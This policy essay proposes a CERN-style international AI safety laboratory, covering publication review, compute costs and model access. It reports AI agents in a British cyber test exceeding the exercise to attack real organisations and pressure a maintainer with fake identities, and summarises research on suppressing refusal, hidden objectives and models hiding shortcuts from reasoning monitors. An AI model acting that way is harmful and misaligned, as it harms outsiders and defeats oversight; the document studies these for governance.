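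The laboratory could also set up tiers of access. Anyone could read the paper, vetted researchers could get the test questions, and only a few people could see the most dangerous material. Seger and colleagues discuss similar arrangements for models, such as remote access for researchers, downloads for approved users, and gradual release to larger groups. Tiers work badly for anything people can copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had leaked them online.

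Delayed release suits weaknesses that developers can fix. Security researchers already delay publishing software flaws, and Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing it. If the treaty allowed a delay of "a reasonable period", as ITER's does, governments would be tempted to stretch it. The eight should set a maximum of 90 days and let the board extend it once if it publishes its reason.

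Researchers can visit a secure site to study material that is too dangerous to copy. Statistics offices let economists study confidential tax records this way. The economists work on the office's computers, and staff check the results before anything leaves the building. The process is slow and inconvenient, and scientists who can't travel or pass the security checks would have no access.

The review can also start before the experiment. Under Dartmouth's policy on dangerous biology, *Institutional Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*, scientists and a biosafety committee weigh the risks and benefits and agree on a plan to limit the risks. The scientists follow this plan both in their experiments and when they communicate their results.

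The council should appoint the review board and define the categories, but delegates should not vote on individual papers, because a government could then block a result that embarrassed one of its companies. The eight could copy CERN's Article III and let each state control the information it supplied, but not the laboratory's own findings. The United States might demand a wider veto on national security grounds. As a compromise, any state could pause a paper for 30 days while it puts its case to the board.

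### One paper from submission to decision

Suppose staff run the supervision trial, in which one model reviews code for flaws that another has planted. They find that the reviewer misses 40 per cent of the flaws, instead of 10 per cent, when the other model presents its code in a certain way. The weakness affects models from six companies.

Before the trial, the researchers filled in a checklist and noted that they might find weaknesses. They agreed with the board to keep exact examples at the secure site until a review.

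On day 1, the researchers submit the paper and a form with their answers to the five questions about attackers and defenders. A publication officer can clear low-risk papers alone but must send any paper that describes an unfixed weakness to the board.

**Day 10.** The board meets. Its five members are two outside security specialists, an expert on misuse, a university scientist who would want to use the results, and a researcher from another part of the laboratory. None works for a government or an affected company. The companies can correct factual errors in the paper but have no vote.

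The board judges that attackers might discover the weakness themselves, though probably not soon, and that publishing the exact examples would let even unskilled people exploit it. Retraining the reviewer partly fixes the problem, reducing the share of flaws it misses from 40 to 15 per cent. The six companies expect the retraining to take 30, 30, 45, 60, 60 and 120 days.

If the laboratory published everything immediately, attackers would have the details while the companies were still working on fixes, for a total of 345 company-days of exposure. With a 90-day delay, only the slowest company would be exposed, for 30 days. Waiting 120 days would bring the total to zero, but smaller developers that the laboratory had not tested would go another month without knowing about the problem. A slow company would also have less reason to hurry if it knew the laboratory would wait.

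The board therefore makes four decisions:

1. Staff send the full details to the six companies that day.
2. The laboratory publishes the paper 90 days later, with the size of the effect, the way the researchers measured it and the partial fix.
3. The exact examples stay at the secure site, where vetted researchers can use them. The board will look at them again after a year and release them unless it finds a new reason not to.
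4. A public register records that the laboratory has delayed a paper about an unfixed weakness, and gives the date when the delay ends.

A lead researcher may object to a publication delay because another group could publish first and get the credit. The laboratory can store a dated copy of the paper as evidence of when the researcher found the weakness. The researcher could also appeal to the director, who can shorten a delay but not lengthen it.

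On day 100, the laboratory publishes the paper. One of the six companies had let people download its model, and some of those people will keep using the old version. The board could not have prevented this, and their continued use is a good reason to publish the partial fix along with the weakness.

The procedure would take little staff time. If the laboratory produced 400 papers a year, 60 went to the board, and each of the five members spent six hours on each paper, the reviews would take 1,800 hours, roughly one full-time job. The greater danger is that the board becomes too cautious, because people will blame it for a paper that helps an attacker but will rarely notice a useful paper it held back. An outside scientist with security clearance should read all the restricted results every year and tell the council which ones the laboratory could have published.

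## Keeping up when equipment and methods date quickly

Even a 90-day delay before publication is long in AI, where companies replace their leading models within months. Treaties and the machines governments build under them take years or decades.

### Treaty time and AI time

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, from proposal to treaty in force | December 1949 to September 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
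| CERN, from proposal to its first large accelerator | December 1949 to November 1959 | 10 years |
| ITER, from first summit to signed treaty | November 1985 to November 2006 | 21 years |
| LHC, from first workshop to first collisions | March 1984 to November 2009 | 25 years 8 months |
| Nvidia's leading chips, from Blackwell to Vera Rubin | 2024 to 2026 | 2 years |
| OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 | Mid-2026 to November 2026 | Less than 6 months |

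Physicists can accept the long wait because their machines last for decades. CERN still uses the Proton Synchrotron, finished in 1959, to accelerate protons on their way to the LHC. Its smaller Synchro-Cyclotron ran for 33 years, and CERN plans to run the LHC until about 2041.

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, releases a new generation every two years. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that each generation runs models roughly five times as fast as the last. Data centres typically retire a chip after about three years, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). If the eight states took as long as CERN's founders, their laboratory would open two chip generations after they proposed it.

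Using AI also gets cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in maths, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

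The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given benchmark score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for real work. One reader pointed out that some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss.

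Suppose the laboratory's trial of how well people can supervise AI agents costs 48 million dollars in compute this year. If prices fell 13-fold, repeating it with the same models next year would cost 3.7 million, or about 10 million at the slower rate. But the laboratory would also want to test the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because newer models use more computing. Falling prices would make old experiments cheaper to repeat, but the laboratory's compute budget would not shrink.

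### What 500 million dollars of chips would be worth

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) points out that people who argue about how fast chips lose value often mean different things by "value". Book value is what the owner paid minus the depreciation charged so far. Replacement value is what the same computing power would cost today. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for the used chip.

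Suppose the laboratory buys chips for 500 million dollars. The table gives their value in millions of dollars on three assumptions.

| Assumption | New | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book value, spread evenly over six years | 500 | 417 | 250 | 83 |
| Replacement value, falling 30% a year | 500 | 350 | 172 | 84 |
| Value in line with hourly rents, falling 18% a year | 500 | 410 | 276 | 185 |

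The 30 per cent rate comes from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which fitted a curve to the prices of data-centre chips per unit of computing power. The 18 per cent rate is the fall in rents for Nvidia's A100, a GPU (the kind of chip that most AI companies use). Amazon rented out the A100 for 4.10 dollars an hour in 2020, and it now rents for between 1.02 and 1.58 dollars, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026).

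Second-hand prices vary more. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to eBay prices and estimated that after five years an A100 sells for about 42 per cent of its launch price and a V100, an older model, for about 18 per cent. The laboratory's chips would sell for 208 million dollars after five years if they followed the A100's curve, and for 92 million if they followed the V100's.

Old chips rarely stop working. Zeoli describes an American research cluster that replaced fewer than 1% of its chips each year, and says Google retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which would cost about 22,000 dollars today, and ran a fairly large language model on it at a useful speed. But old chips use more energy, and on a typical electricity grid they can cause over 40 times the carbon emissions of new ones for each word the model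 produces. The laboratory could still give its old chips to universities that study small models and have cheap, clean electricity.

How much the laboratory must spend to keep its standing depends on what it wants to keep up with. If it only wants its chips to stay worth 500 million dollars at current prices, it must spend 150 million a year, half of its compute budget, to replace the 30 per cent of their value that they lose. Its computing power would still grow by 43 per cent a year, because the same money buys more each year.

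Keeping the same share of the world's computing power would cost far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the total had grown 2.6-fold in a year. To keep pace, the laboratory would have to add 1.6 times its original capacity in the first year, which would cost 560 million dollars at 70 per cent of the original price. The cost would rise to 1.02 billion in the second year, more than the laboratory's whole budget, and 1.86 billion in the third. The eight should therefore accept that their share will shrink and choose work that a smaller share can support.

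### Renting and owning

Zeoli gives figures for the H100, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. Buying one in late 2023 cost about 40,000 dollars, including a share of the server and network, and running it cost about 40 cents an hour. A laboratory that used the chip 70 per cent of the time would pay 2.57 dollars per hour of use over three years, or 1.49 dollars over six. A one-year rental contract cost 2.35 dollars an hour in March 2026. At that rental price, buying is cheaper only if the laboratory uses the chip for more than about three years and four months.

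Chip rents also change suddenly. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in the five months to March 2026. In September, the Korean news story 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the hourly price on one trading platform had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. At $3.28 an hour, the laboratory's compute budget would buy 91 million chip-hours instead of 150 million, and the director would have to cancel approved projects.

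A mixture of buying and renting chips is safer. The laboratory would want its own chips at the secure site, since companies are unlikely to let it copy a private model to a rented data centre. It could spend 100 million dollars of its compute budget on new chips each year and rent the rest on contracts of up to two years. If its chips lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the fleet would level off at the equivalent of about 333 million dollars of new chips. Buying a batch every year would also keep the laboratory from depending on a single generation of chips.

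### Working before the treaty takes effect

CERN's founders started work before they had a permanent treaty. Kowarski described how eleven European governments signed an agreement in February 1952 creating a provisional council, which had 18 months to plan the laboratory and draft the treaty. The agreement would take effect once five states had fully accepted it and their promised contributions came to 100,000 dollars.

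That took eleven weeks. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without needing further approval at home, France ratified in April and Sweden on 2 May. The council met three days later. Belgium, Norway and Greece took until 1953 or 1954 to ratify, but the agreement let states take part in the meantime if they had signed and promised a contribution. Kowarski thought ratification was quick because the sums were so small.

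The provisional council extended its own term in June 1953, when the permanent treaty was ready for signature. By the time the treaty took effect in September 1954, CERN had 120 staff, and builders had been digging at the Geneva site for four months. The council had spent 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3 per cent of the estimate for CERN's first seven years. That money would have been wasted if parliaments had rejected the treaty. The early start helped CERN stay ahead of Brookhaven, an American laboratory that was building a similar accelerator.

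A laboratory can start work before its treaty is finished, but ITER shows the risk of doing so. Its partners worked on the design under interim agreements from 1988 and did not commit to building the reactor until 2006. Interim work is cheap, so governments can easily put off the expensive decision to build.

Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate, gets the credit for proposing CERN at a 1949 conference, but he didn't attend. Raoul Dautry, a French official, read out his message, which did not mention nuclear physics. Kowarski, who was involved in the early work, gave much of the credit to Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of natural sciences. Auger chose advisers for their expertise instead of asking each government to send a representative. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist, then ran the provisional organisation as its secretary general.

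Seifert, an advocate of a CERN for AI, credits Amaldi with the leading role and most of the persuading. He calls his own essay "~propaganda" and a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, so Kowarski's account is better evidence on who did what. Kowarski confirms that a few scientists with good political contacts did most of the early work, and that the senior officers were part-time.

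The eight could sign a similar two-year agreement that would take effect once five of them had signed and promised a total of 50 million dollars. That would pay 80 people for a year and buy 15 million chip-hours at 2 dollars each. The staff could work at existing institutes and start the supervision trial on openly available models while officials drafted the treaty. The provisional body should not buy a building or hold a company's private model, because it would lack the legal standing to protect either.

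Kowarski thought CERN succeeded partly because the plan to build a huge machine inspired people in a way that a vaguer aim, such as the future of physics, would not have. This explanation fits AI less well, because a safety laboratory has no such machine. Its founders should instead promise a specific result, such as a published measurement of how often human supervisors miss an AI agent's mistakes.

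### EMBL's limited contracts

EMBL deals with change by regularly replacing its people and its plans. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, new research leaders get a five-year contract and can stay for at most nine years if outside scientists on its Scientific Advisory Committee review their work favourably. EMBL also limits the length of some non-research posts, and has advertised a strategy post for three years, renewable up to nine.

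Reviewers also assess whole research units every four years, according to EMBL's job advertisement *Head of the Cell Biology and Biophysics Unit*. EMBL starts a new scientific programme every five years, and notes that techniques nobody had heard of can become essential in that time. The next programme starts in 2027, under a new director general, Anthony Hyman (EMBL (2026)).

People's skills usually date more slowly than chips. Someone who joined a laboratory in December 2017 arrived just after Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and before anyone had built a chatbot like ChatGPT. That person would have had to learn new tools several times, but would still use the same statistics and take the same care in setting up experiments.

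Some methods date more quickly than others. The basic test in interpretability, switching off a component, works on one generation of models after another, but the list of components that researchers find in one model is of little use for the next. A set of test questions stops being useful when models can answer nearly all of them or when the questions leak into the training data.

Limited contracts would force the laboratory to recruit constantly against companies that pay more. If 80 of its 400 staff were permanent, because they ran security, the building and the accounts, and the other 320 could stay for nine years at most, at least 36 people would leave each year, or 64 if they stayed for five years on average. But departing staff would take their skills to national institutes and universities. The laboratory could also stop a line of research more easily, since fewer people would depend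 on it for a permanent job.

The eight should copy the nine-year limit for researchers but review their work after three years instead of five. A researcher whose subject had become pointless could then move to another while there was still time to do useful work on it.

### Programmes, reviews and a closing date

A treaty dates quickly if it describes equipment. CERN's 1953 convention named two accelerators and gave their energies. In December 1967 the Council agreed on amendments to allow more programmes and another laboratory, but according to CERN they did not take effect until January 1971. The amended text still lists particular machines, but it also permits any other programme that fits CERN's purposes. An AI laboratory's treaty should not name specific chips, models or research methods.

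Under CERN's present rules, the Council can close a programme without closing CERN. The eight governments could go further and make every research programme end after three years unless the council renews it. Starting a programme should take two-thirds of the members, as at CERN, but five votes out of eight should be enough to renew one, so that three governments can't shut down good work.

Outside reviewers would report at the end of the second year, which would give staff a year's notice if the programme is going to end. Shorter programmes would keep up with AI better, but researchers would spend too much time writing reports and proposals. The laboratory should also leave a tenth of its annual budget, $100 million, unassigned for questions that nobody foresaw when the council approved the programmes.

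The eight would do better to let programmes expire and leave the laboratory's own future to the members' vote in the seventh year than to put a closing date in the treaty, for example after ten years, as some people would. A closing date would stop members from keeping the laboratory open out of habit, and governments might find it easier to join something temporary. But good staff would start to leave two or three years before the end, and companies would hesitate to lend models to a laboratory that might soon close.

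### Questions that outlast a model

| Question | How long an answer lasts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model help someone make a biological weapon? | Until the next model or a major update | Each model has different abilities and safeguards |
| Which requests get past a model's safeguards? | Weeks or months | Developers fix some weaknesses and attackers find others |
| What does a particular component inside a model do? | As long as people use the model | Training produces different components each time |
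| Does penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning teach it to hide cheating? | Probably several generations | The answer depends on how companies train models, which changes more slowly |
| How can a tester tell whether a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test? | Possibly decades | The problem remains even if the techniques change |
| How much evidence should a developer provide before releasing a model? | Decades, with revisions | It depends on how much risk people will accept |

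A treaty laboratory suits the last three questions best. National institutes can test a new model in days, but a treaty laboratory's council normally meets only twice a year. The laboratory should still do some quick testing, because researchers who never work with the newest models may study problems that no longer exist. If training methods changed completely, some answers that looked durable would need rechecking.

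A long-lived institution can also collect evidence that short projects can't. The laboratory could repeat the same supervision trial on each new generation of models and publish how the results change. If reviewers missed 40 per cent of planted flaws one year, 30 per cent the next and 35 per cent the year after, governments would know that supervision was not improving steadily.

The laboratory should keep copies of old models at its secure site. When a researcher invents a better test, staff could run it on models from the past ten years to find out whether a problem is new or earlier tests missed it. Companies may be more willing to lend a retired model than their newest one, since a thief would gain less from stealing it.

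## Getting compute and models from private companies

CERN owns the Large Hadron Collider, so physicists who want to study the highest-energy collisions have to go to CERN. An AI safety laboratory would instead depend on a few companies, most of them American, that own the best models and most of the compute. These companies can refuse to share either, and their governments can stop them from sharing.

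### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI found that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Their capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for governments and universities. About three-quarters of AI supercomputers are in the United States, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China comes next.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The companies that build the best models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The last column compares each estimate with the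 17,000 chips that the eight states' laboratory could rent all year for 300 million dollars, treating each chip as an H100.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Multiple of the laboratory's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | About 100 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | About 90 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | About 70 |
| Meta | 996,000 | About 60 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | About 35 |

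The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The estimates also include chips used to serve customers. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so its researchers had roughly 50 times as much compute as the laboratory would have.

The gap is widening. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts of their capital spending for 2026: 220 billion dollars at Amazon, 195 to 205 billion at Google, 170 billion at Microsoft and 135 to 145 billion at Meta. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total of 720 to 740 billion is nearly three times what they spent two years ago. Some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Even so, the four companies spend about 2 billion dollars a day, which equals the laboratory's annual budget every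 half day. In less than a day, they spend as much as CERN's members owe for all of 2026 (1,232 million francs).

One billion dollars a year is a lot by the standards of public spending on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 3.7 billion dollars of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024. The American government committed 20.4 billion in contracts and grants over the same period. But private investors put 285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

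### What 1 billion dollars buys

In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. The table uses that price per chip and two rental prices: the $2 an hour assumed so far and the $3.28 an hour that H100s reached on one trading platform in September 2026.

| Spending | Chips bought | Chips rented for a year at $2 an hour | Chips rented for a year at $3.28 an hour |
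|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million dollars (the compute budget) | 8,600 | 17,000 | 10,400 |
| 1 billion dollars (the whole budget) | 29,000 | 57,000 | 35,000 |

Purchased chips last several years, but they need a building, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at 38 billion dollars, chips included. At that rate 1 billion dollars would buy 26 megawatts, compared with the 1,900 megawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

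The laboratory also could not afford to train a frontier model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The laboratory could perhaps pay for one such run by giving up a year's compute for everything else, but the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, only about 500 million of it on the final runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments and other research, such as testing what worked at a larger scale. A laboratory that had not done those experiments would probably waste its one run.

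The Centre for Future Generations wants a European laboratory to build frontier models, with a budget similar to the leading companies'. Juijn and colleagues budgeted 30 to 35 billion euros, which the eight states' laboratory would need more than 30 years to pay. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five campuses, so that Europe could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI chips, and the 400,000 chips are equivalent to about 1 million H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate. That is roughly as much computing power as Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2025, but less than Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had.

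### What each kind of research needs

Most safety research does not need that much compute, but it does need access to models. Researchers can study open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download the weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open models and found that one pattern of internal activity in each largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing. No company could have prevented the study, which showed developers how fragile this kind of safeguard is.

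Testing a company's private model requires at least permission to run it. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. They varied the reason for the research, the type of task, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. They also checked that the models could not reliably tell the simulated work from records of real use. They did this without access to the models' internals, though one model was an early version that was not available to the public.

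Being able to query a model is sometimes not enough to audit it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but outsiders already lack some information about training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much data they use or how long they train their latest models.

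Finally, some questions are about training itself. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts, and Google's results of October 2026 suggested the same. Both companies were able to compare training runs with and without this penalty. The laboratory could do the same with small models, but to find out whether the result holds for a frontier model, it would have to design the experiment and persuade a company to run it.

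| Access | Who must agree | Could the laboratory afford the compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | Nobody | Yes |
| Run a closed model | The company, especially if testers want its safeguards switched off | Yes |
| Examine a closed model's weights | The company, and probably its government | Yes, for most studies |
| Train small models | Nobody | Yes |
| Train a frontier model | The company, as a partner | No |

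The eight states therefore need companies' permission more than they need companies' scale.

### Buying, renting and borrowing

If the laboratory spent 100 million dollars a year on chips for its secure site, it would get about 2,900 at 35,000 dollars each. It would be a small customer in a market with shortages. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Suppliers are likely to serve their largest customers first, so the eight governments could help by reserving capacity jointly, a year or two ahead.

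Renting compute would make the laboratory a customer of companies whose models it studies, but it could choose among many suppliers. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Developers also rent from one another. For example, SpaceX builds its own models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Companies might also offer free chips or model access. A gift of 100 million dollars in chip time would cover a third of the laboratory's compute budget, but the four biggest spenders together spend that much in about 70 minutes. A company could easily afford the gift and could just as easily threaten to withdraw it. Like voluntary contributions from states, such gifts should support only extra work that can stop at short notice.

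The United States might ask to count American companies' gifts towards its own $250 million contribution. The other members should refuse unless the American government has paid for them. A company sets the price of access to its own model, so the cost of such a gift is unclear, and a government could meet much of its obligation without spending any money.

### Agreements and laws

National AI institutes mostly rely on voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a trusted testing partner of several developers and can switch off filters that the public cannot. Some companies may go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's investor prospectus to mean that the company accepts evaluators working inside it, though Anthropic says it won't unilaterally slow the development of its models.

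Voluntary agreements are quick to sign and easy to adapt. Engineers will also help outsiders more when they want a test to succeed than when they are obeying an order. But a company can end a voluntary agreement after a bad result or a change of owner or chief executive.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. In some cases, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could appoint the laboratory's staff as its experts, which would give the laboratory a legal route to models sold in France, Germany and Italy, including those from American developers.

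The other five states could pass similar laws, and a company that wanted to sell in any of the eight would have to give the laboratory access. The seven states other than the United States have a combined GDP of about 21 trillion dollars, so few companies could ignore them. A company could still delay a product in those countries, as Apple and Meta did in Europe in 2024 when they objected to EU rules. A law works better for getting permission to run a model than to examine its weights, because a company can technically comply while making the work slow and difficult.

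The eight should use both agreements and laws. Agreements would govern everyday work, and the laws would apply if a company refused or withdrew. A company that knows the government can demand access has more reason to negotiate a workable arrangement.

### The British test of July 2026

A test that AISI ran in July shows why special access matters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two simulated computer networks, which AI agents had to break into as a test of their hacking skill. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and used its status as a testing partner to switch off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks.

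On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

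Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3 per cent). These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, and the agent believed it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. But some agents also went outside it when the task was set up properly.

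The public versions of these models have the filters switched on, so ordinary users were unlikely to have seen this behaviour. AISI could also read the full record of each run, which let it investigate why the agent acted as it did. It replayed the scenario and published the results as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would behave as well in real use.

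AISI's own precautions failed too. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI now plans to monitor tests live and to require a specific reason for any internet access.

A treaty body is usually immune from national courts, so if one of the laboratory's agents damaged a Canadian company's software, the company might have no way to sue. The treaty should waive immunity for harm that the laboratory's experiments cause to outsiders, and the laboratory should carry insurance.

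### When a government cuts access

A company that wants to co-operate may not be free to do so. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls this a licensing system in practice. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration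 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other governments therefore could not take the framework into account in their plans.

If the laboratory had 30 days to study a model before its release, and an order like June's blocked access for 19 of them, the remaining 11 days would be too few for most trials. Putting the laboratory in the United States would not solve the problem, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Keeping a copy of the weights on a server in Europe would not solve it either. The laboratory might keep the copy, but the company could face penalties for helping the laboratory use it, and the host state would be in a dispute with its most powerful ally.

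American officials would not sign a treaty that took away their power to block exports on security grounds. ITER's treaty doesn't require that of any member, and neither does CERN's. The eight could still agree to limit how a member uses the power:

1. A government gives the laboratory 30 days' notice before it blocks access, except in an emergency.
2. It explains its reasons in writing to the council, in secret if necessary.
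3. The block ends after 90 days unless the government explains again why it is still needed.
4. The laboratory seals any copy it already holds instead of returning it, and resumes the study if the block ends.
5. While the block lasts, researchers from that state compete for compute as non-members.

The United States could break any of these promises, and the other seven could do little beyond what the last one allows. That is a serious weakness, but leaving the United States out would be worse, because its government could still control what American companies share, and the laboratory would lose a quarter of its budget and any say in how Washington used that control.

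The laboratory can protect itself better by planning for interruptions. Each proposal to study a closed American model should name a substitute, such as an open-weight model or one from a developer in another member state. Switching to an open-weight model would set a project back by about four months of AI progress but would not end it. Few closed substitutes exist. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American parent company.

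### Suppliers that the laboratory studies

A company that supplies the laboratory could influence its results without an open threat. Staff who need the company's next model might describe a weakness more gently, or study a different one. The company might supply a version it has prepared for the test. It could also offer a job to the researcher who knows most about its models.

The British case offers some reassurance about independence. AISI depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, but it published embarrassing findings about both companies' models and worked with both on the investigation. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the incident would have been difficult to hide, because the agents had already contacted outsiders, whom AISI then had to inform. Publishing a weakness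 that appeared only inside the institute would be a harder test of its independence.

Companies that examine themselves have a bigger conflict of interest, and even honest checks can miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of earlier cyber tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and on 30 July it reported three. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of records that its search had missed. It noticed the set because it was collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

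The laboratory could reduce the conflict with a few rules:

- It pays the ordinary price for the compute and model use that its core work needs.
- It rents no more than a third of its compute from one company, or about 67 million dollars' worth if it spends 200 million on rentals.
- Each access agreement guarantees the right to publish, subject only to the laboratory's own review of dangerous results.
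- Staff own no shares in AI companies, and visitors do not study their employers' models.
- A public register lists every request for access and whether the company granted, refused or withdrew it.

The register matters most because it makes retaliation visible. If one of six companies stopped letting the laboratory examine its models a month after a critical paper, while the other five continued, customers and regulators would have reason to suspect retaliation.

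Staff should also check that the model they receive is the same one the company sells to the public. They could send the same 1,000 test questions to both, using an ordinary account for the public version. If the supplied model refused 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and the public one 80 per cent, the difference would be far too large to be chance. The company would then have to explain the difference, which might have a good reason, such as a recent update.

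### CERN's agreement with Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French developer of large AI models. CERN says their first project will be a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out from a detector's signals which particles a collision produced. The partners want one model to do much of this, and also to flag unexpected signals and assess designs for future detectors. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the physics community should be able to share the results. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) noted that the partners had disclosed no budget or timeline.

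CERN's agreement with Mistral is a small precedent, suggesting that a treaty organisation can work with an AI company without giving it a vote, much as CERN has accepted private gifts towards its next collider. But the announced work covers models for science, and CERN will not judge whether Mistral's commercial products are safe. CERN also has about a million terabytes of collision data and the physicists who understand it, which Mistral can't get elsewhere.

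The AI safety laboratory would need to offer companies something equally hard to get elsewhere. It could compare models from rival companies, which the rivals will not easily let one another do. A hospital or bank choosing a model might trust that comparison more than a company's own tests, which would give developers with safe models a reason to take part. Developers with the most to hide would still have a reason to stay away, so the eight governments would need the power to compel them to give access.
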